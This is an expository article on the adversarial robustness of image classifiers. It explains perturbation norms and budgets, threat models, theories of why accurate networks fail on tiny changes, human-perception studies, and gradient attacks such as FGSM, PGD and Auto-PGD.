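# Adversarial robustness of high-accuracy image classifiers and the tools for testing it

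## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Good classifiers correctly label nearly all ordinary test photographs, but an attacker can make them mislabel nearly all the same photographs with changes a person would hardly see. For example, the last entry in RobustBench's public ranking for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, is a network with ordinary training and no defense. It labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value in an image by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

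A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack of limited size. As of April 2026, the best defended network in the same table has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Defended networks also still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, and *VanillaBench* (2026), which compared the two kinds, found that the gap was widest on harder image datasets.

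### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour pictures, 10,000 of them for testing, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The picture is then a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

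ImageNet is a larger and harder collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the annual contest that produced the version in general use. That version has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training photographs from Flickr and other search engines, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organizers kept the test labels secret, so researchers mostly test on the validation photographs. These vary in size, so researchers commonly scale and crop each one to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

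A classifier turns the list of numbers into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets the scores 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. The margin is the score of the correct class minus that of the highest-scoring wrong class, here 4 − 3 = 1. If someone alters the photograph and the scores become 3, 4 and 1, the margin is −1 and the classifier wrongly answers dog.

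Training and attacks both need a loss, which is a smooth measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. A class's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values over all classes. In the example, the probability of "cat" falls from about 0.71 to 0.26, and the loss rises from 0.35 to 1.35.

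The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the calculation changes. Engineers who train a network compute the gradient with respect to its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and move the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this is a list of 3,072 slopes, one per colour value, and the sign of each slope shows whether raising that value a little would raise or lower the loss. One backward pass through the network produces the whole list, so attacks of this kind take little computation.

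### Norms and budgets

The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original. A norm measures its size as a single number. Four norms are in common use, and which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. For example, in a piece of an image with only four values, suppose perturbation A raises the first value by 3 and lowers the second by 4, while perturbation B raises all four by 2.

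| Norm | What it measures | A: (+3, −4, 0, 0) | B: (+2, +2, +2, +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | total of the changes, ignoring sign | 7 | 8 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 | √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 | 2 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes are 255 times smaller. A is smaller than B in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An ℓ0 limit lets an attacker change a few values by any amount, while an ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every value, but only slightly.

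The limit is called the budget, ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the ranking, sets it at 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A colour value of 120 can therefore change to anything from 112 to 128 under the CIFAR-10 budget, and from 116 to 124 under the ImageNet budget. The maximum shifts are about 3.1% and 1.6% of the full range. There is also an ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, which allows rather different attacks. Shifting all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times that budget, but an attacker could shift a single value by half the full range. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm and budget are given.

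The budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues took them from earlier papers, reasoning that such small changes should not change the true label. There is no special reason to choose 8/255 over 7/255 or 10/255, and a few entries in the RobustBench table were tested at 0.031, or about 7.9/255. Upper limits are easier to set. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess at that budget. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.2 already makes most images unrecognizable, whereas people can often still read a handwritten digit at 0.3.

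Norms are also a crude measure of what people notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values but hardly changes what people see. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are "highly limited" as a description of real attackers, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails within a tiny budget will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. However, a model that resists every tiny perturbation may still fail on the rotated photograph.

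### The two optimization problems

Finding an adversarial example is an optimization problem, and researchers pose it in two ways. Let y be the correct label and L the loss. A fixed-budget attack is a search for the worst result within a set budget:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack is a search for the smallest perturbation that causes any error at all:

minimize ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) giving its highest score to a class other than y

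In both cases, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Neither problem has a closed-form solution when f is a deep network, so attacks take many small steps, usually along the gradient. The fixed-budget search tests whether each image has an adversarial example at one value of ε, while the minimum-norm search produces a distance that can be compared with any ε.

Robust accuracy follows directly from these distances. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on x as δ*(x), and define robust accuracy at a budget ε as

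ρ(ε) = the share of test images for which ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε

Suppose a test set has five images whose smallest ℓ∞ perturbations are 0, 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 10/255. The model misclassifies the image at distance 0 without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is therefore 80% at a budget of zero, where it equals clean accuracy. It falls to 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255, 20% at 8/255 and zero at 10/255. The robustness curve plots these values against the budget. A minimum-norm attack produces the curve by searching once per image and sorting the distances, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to repeat the search for each budget. The curves of two models can cross, so that one model is more accurate at small budgets and the other at large ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses such a pair to show why a designer might prefer the classifier with the lower clean accuracy.

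Many papers report the attack success rate instead, but they differ on which images to count. In the five-image example at 8/255, the model is wrong on four of the five images after the attack, a rate of 80%. Leaving out the image it got wrong before the attack gives three of four, or 75%.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is defined over every perturbation within the budget, which is too many to test. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by −8 to +8 in whole steps, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

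A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, because anyone can run the altered picture through the model. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example lies within the budget or the search missed one because of a poor step size, too few steps or an uninformative gradient. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. The distance found by a minimum-norm attack is therefore at least as large as the true smallest distance, and the robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound. A better attack could lower the 73.71% measured for the best defended network, while the ordinary network is already at 0.0%. Guaranteeing a lower bound on the distance or the accuracy requires a mathematical proof.

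### Threat models

A robustness test also depends on its threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be all the scores or just the winning label, or has no access at all. Biggio and Roli also describe a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the type of model but has to train a substitute for it on similar data. They add that every attacker knows something about the model; someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. Evaluators usually assume the white-box case because an attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box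 ones, but not the reverse. This assumption also follows an older rule from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. Getting a cat classified as anything but a cat should be easier than getting it classified as a truck, but targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that the untargeted search misses, so careful testers do both. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, reserving it for attacks on particular images or users.

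In most of this research, the attacker may change the pixel values directly, within a norm budget. Croce and colleagues consider this realistic where someone can submit a digital file, and much less so for attacks on objects in the physical world. Worst-case testing is useful even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million such trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search may find it directly.

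### The discoveries of 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to work on spam filters in 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a message past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. The subject took its present form in 2013, when two papers each posed one of the two optimization problems.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) set a maximum distance between the altered input and the original in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017. Within that distance, they used gradient descent to push the classifier's score as far as possible towards the wrong answer, because an input that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop by moving the boundary. They made a simple classifier read a handwritten "3" as a "7". They also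 attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who had only 100 sample files and a home-made copy of the detector did nearly as well.

Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in the same experiments, partly because of a weakness in the attack. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped where it began. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards legitimate files, many more of the attacks succeeded.

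In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization method, to look for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would make a network misclassify an image. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest the year before, labelled them all "ostrich". On handwritten digits, their perturbations reduced accuracy to 0%, while much heavier random noise reduced it only to 51%, so the direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size. They also found that an image made to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data. This effect is called transfer.

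Researchers also tried the obvious remedy, adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that this was impractical at the time because making each example took so much computation.

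## Why accurate classifiers fail on tiny changes

Researchers first blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training images instead of learning general rules. In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later papers have pointed to patterns that people cannot see, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a shortage of training data, and crowding inside the network. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

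### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Take a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. Suppose that each value contributes to the margin with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the margin is 0.5, so the answer is correct. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change takes only about 0.0003 off the margin, but together they take off

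3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The margin falls from 0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. The attacker does not need the whole budget, since the smallest sufficient change is 0.5 / (3,072 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0163 per value, or about 4.2/255.

In general, the shift is ε × m × n for n inputs with an average weight of size m. The possible shift grows with the number of inputs because an ℓ∞ budget does not limit how many of them can change. Random changes have a much smaller effect because they mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, here about 0.017. That is 55 times smaller than the worst case and far too small to overcome a margin of 0.5.

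Real linear models fail in this way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction for the model raised the error rate to 99%. Changes of the same size, applied along the signs of the gradient, made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. Networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked ones.

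The linear argument is incomplete for deep networks, which have no fixed weight for each pixel. Many are piecewise linear, which means the scores are linear within a small region of the input space, but the weights change at the region's border. If the argument held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing the regions along a line, and found that the attack direction crossed more of them than a random direction did. A looser version could still be right, because the weights can change at every border and still move the score in mostly the same direction.

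More fundamentally, linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why ordinary training produces networks that respond to these particular changes. A linear model's score must change when its input moves in the direction of its weights, but a deep network could in principle keep its scores constant around each training image and still separate the classes.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

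*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that networks respond to tiny changes to an image because those changes alter patterns that help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any such pattern, whether or not people can see it.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker adds a change δ to each image to make y·f(x + δ) as small as the attack budget allows. For example, a feature that measures a faint texture as +0.1 on cats and −0.1 on dogs is useful, but an attacker who can shift that value by 0.2 can give a cat image the value of a dog image. Such features are called non-robust.

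"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) reports an experiment that trained networks on images that looked mislabelled. The researchers took each CIFAR-10 training picture, picked a wrong class at random and added a perturbation, with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network choose that class. They then labelled the picture with the wrong class, so a picture that still looked like a cat to a person might be labelled "truck". A new network trained only on these pictures labelled 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on normal data and 10% for guessing.

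Some visible evidence for the new label might have leaked into these pictures, so a stricter version of the experiment always gave each class the label of the next class on the list. Every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". A network that relied on visible shapes would then call a real cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, accuracy was 87.9% with the first procedure and 64.4% with the stricter one. These results are hard to explain unless the perturbations contained real information about the classes.

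The other experiment removed non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues started from a network that had undergone adversarial training. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure starting from an ordinary network.

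| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data made the network considerably more robust, though much less robust than adversarial training did. The vulnerability therefore comes from the data as well as the training method.

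This explanation does not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

### The geometry of many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for a cause that would apply to any classifier. They trained a network on a synthetic task, telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, which cannot change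 the true class. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even if a classifier's errors all sit in one cap around a pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach nearly to the equator, and so comes close to most points. If the classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error in n dimensions can be at most about

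Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% errors and 500 dimensions, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Three quite different networks all came close to this limit, which suggests that on the spheres the only way to become much more robust is to make almost no errors.

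Geometry alone probably doesn't explain the errors on photographs. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors on MNIST that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of about 1.3. Geometry would have allowed distances about five times larger, so something else must account for the shortfall. Adversarial training also makes networks more robust without reducing their errors on ordinary images, which could not happen if they were already at the geometric limit.

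The limit also depends on how the data are spread out. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that robust classifiers exist when each class is concentrated in a small region of the space, which seems to describe photographs better than an even spread over a sphere. Even for the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier that needs only a modest amount of data. It compares distances between points, because two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther from points on either sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result is a warning about geometry and is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

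### Too little data to learn robustly

A network may also need more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a simple artificial problem with two classes, centred at +θ and −θ in d dimensions. Each value in θ is about 1 in size, and each example is its class centre plus random noise, which can be several times stronger than the signal in any one value.

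A learner can reach 99% clean accuracy from a single labelled example by using that example as its list of weights. These weights are mostly noise, but on a new example the noise largely cancels while the signal adds up over all d values. An attacker can undo this by pushing along every weight, noise included, as in the linear argument above. Averaging n examples makes the noise √n times smaller, but the attack still works until n reaches roughly ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed grows with √d, and √d is about 55 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture.

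Schmidt and colleagues' experiments on real images fit this. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. On MNIST the gap was very small, and accuracy under attack reached about 90%. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can remove small perturbations by rounding each pixel. They showed that rounding also removes the need for extra data in an artificial problem with two-valued inputs.

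More data would help in that case, but a shortage of data cannot explain why networks learned real classes from pictures with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues see the two findings as compatible because robust training discards the non-robust features. That leaves less information in each picture, so the network needs more pictures.

### Features that share directions

The newest explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's output numbers. The ImageNet classifier ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. When a network needs more features than a layer has numbers, it can represent them by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called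 superposition.

Overlapping features interfere with each other, so activating one also slightly activates the others. On an ordinary image few features are active, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many at once, and the interference adds up inside the network just as small input changes do in the linear argument. If a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, raising those 100 by 0.1 each adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to its activation, although nothing in the picture corresponds to that feature.

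Gorton and Lewis (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025) tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real ImageNet network, they could test only whether greater robustness reduces superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a layer's output into separate features, worked better on more robust networks. This suggests, but only indirectly, that those networks have less superposition.

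Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the most exact test so far in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In small networks whose feature directions they could read off, they calculated the best perturbation in advance and compared it with the one a gradient attack found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

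They also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. They measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. With a final layer of two numbers, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten numbers, one per class, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation only 0.16. Without this narrowing, the correlation was 0.14 under the mildest regularization they tried and 0.79 under the strongest, which compressed the network's internal representation.

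Superposition is thus enough to cause adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. It is still unclear how much of the vulnerability of ordinary, accurate networks superposition explains. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the experiments on image classifiers measured correlations with overlaps in the final layer and did not identify the features in earlier layers.

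### Why the same image fools different networks

Shared features are a simple explanation for transfer, which attackers exploit when they cannot see inside a model. Suppose two networks both learn to use a faint texture as evidence for "dog". Adding that texture to a picture of a cat will raise the dog score in both, even if the attacker has seen only one of them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on pictures perturbed to fool a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Each picture was labelled with the wrong class that the ResNet-50 assigned to it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. Nakkiran's perturbations are consistent with this result, since they don't fool other networks and networks trained on them learn nothing useful.

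*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already found that networks tend to make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The paper attributed this to similar weights learned from the same data.

In superposition, the overlaps between feature directions matter more than the directions themselves. If one network's features are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs in their artificial data were correlated. When the inputs were independent, each network could arrange its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern of correlations across all the classes forced nearly the same arrangement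 on every network, 98% transferred.

### Whether the same images affect people

If perturbations contain real information about classes, people might respond to that information too. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer. They added a layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does to each of ten ImageNet networks, then built perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations shifted colour values by up to 32 out of 255, which is visible but does not normally change what a person sees when given enough time.

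The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation upside down, which controlled for the possibility that any noise of that strength would make the task harder. In another test, the pictures belonged to neither class (an airplane, for instance), and people still chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance would predict.

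In the Google DeepMind study *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) give an effect size for what appear to be the same data. The perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control (95% confidence interval; Cohen's d = 0.66, a medium effect). They add that some of this increase may come from the perturbation hiding important parts of the picture. With unlimited time, people still confused cats and dogs somewhat more often, 13.5% against 8.9%.

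Their new experiments used much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 out of 255, and let participants look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment with 389 people, one version pushed networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The photograph showed neither, and the question alternated between the two. Over all perturbation sizes, people followed the perturbation 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With changes of only 2 out of 255, they followed it on 52% of trials. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3%.

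The effect on people is therefore real but tiny compared with the effect on networks. Researchers disagree to some extent about other kinds of adversarial image, including abstract patterns that networks confidently label as objects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people can often guess the label a machine will give. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for superficial clues such as colour and for the answers people could choose from. The cat-or-truck experiment is less open to this objection, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question.

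### Whether robust networks categorize as people do

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks, which ignore most of the changes that people ignore, also categorize images much as people do. They studied four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched with an image generator and made 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example when one classified a picture as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people each chose between the two labels for 168 pictures, so ten people judged each picture.

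Each classifier agreed with people on only 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even where all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The 50% average is partly a result of the test's design. Two classifiers disagree on each picture, so a person's answer always agrees with exactly one of them, and the four scores must average about 50%. The main finding is that none of the four stood out. Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that a classifier that categorized pictures as people do would have scored about 86%.

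Another 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, higher robust accuracy was not associated with better agreement with participants.

The classifiers' training covered changes of up to 4/255 to natural photographs, and the generated pictures lie well outside that range, so these results don't mean that the defenses failed. Reznik and colleagues tested only classifiers trained for this one ℓ∞ budget, and networks trained for other kinds of perturbation might match people better or worse.

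## Finding the smallest perturbation with the model's gradients

White-box attacks start from the gradient of the loss. Computing it takes two queries, one forward and one backward pass through the model. The attacks differ in how they turn the gradient into a perturbation.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

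x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here, sign replaces each slope in the gradient ∇L(x) with +1, −1 or 0. Every colour value with a nonzero slope moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε raises the loss more. For a deep network, FGSM is an approximation that works only if the slopes stay roughly the same from x to x′.

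FGSM is often good enough against undefended networks. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. With a budget of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

An image with only two pixels is enough to make FGSM fail. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, and suppose that the margin is

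m(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.4a − 0.1b + 0.4ab

The unaltered image is at (0, 0), where the margin is 0.5, and the attacker wants to make the margin negative. The margin's slope is −0.4 + 0.4b for the first pixel and −0.1 + 0.4a for the second. Both slopes are negative at the start, so raising either pixel lowers the margin, and FGSM raises both by the full budget. But the margin at (1, 1) is still 0.4, because the 0.4ab term, which is zero at the start, adds back 0.4 of the 0.5 that the linear terms remove. Changing the budget would not help, since the margin never falls below 0.34 along this diagonal. However, there is an adversarial example at (1, −1), where the margin is −0.2.

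### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)))

The step size is η, and P is a projection that moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. With an ℓ∞ budget, P clips each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. With an ℓ2 budget, the attack shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, and each step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. Kurakin and colleagues had already applied FGSM repeatedly, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established the version that most researchers now call PGD.

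In the two-pixel case, PGD with a step size of 0.5 lowers the margin as follows:

| Step | Position (a, b) | Slope for a | Slope for b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −0.4 | +0.3 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.05 |

After the first step, the slope for b has changed sign, so PGD starts lowering the second pixel instead of raising it. In the third step, the projection keeps a at 1 while b continues to fall, and the model misclassifies the image. One more step would reach (1, −1), the worst point within the budget.

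At that point both pixels have changed by the maximum amount, ε, as most values do in real ℓ∞ attacks. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,000 adversarial examples made with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε.

PGD can still fail if the step size is wrong. Twenty steps of 0.01 would reach only (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is still 0.42. The starting point also matters. If PGD starts at (−1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, it moves to (−0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 1). There the slope for a is zero and b cannot rise further, so the search stays at a margin of 0.4.

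Testers therefore often run PGD several times from random points within the budget. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), the 2017 paper reported that many such runs ended at similar local maxima of the loss, and argued from this that PGD is the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. However, later gradient-only attacks have found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

### Auto-PGD

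In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They observed that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running PGD longer adds little. Very small steps delay this but do not improve the result. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the number of iterations.

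Each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point z, then blends that step with the previous move:

z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)))

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 · (z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾))

The step size starts at 2ε, which is large enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

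- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving, the search restarts from the best point it has found. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch lets the search explore the whole region, and the shorter later ones let it settle near the best point. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and four halvings reduce it to 1/255.

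Auto-PGD can use either of two losses. One is cross-entropy, whose gradient is

∇L = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

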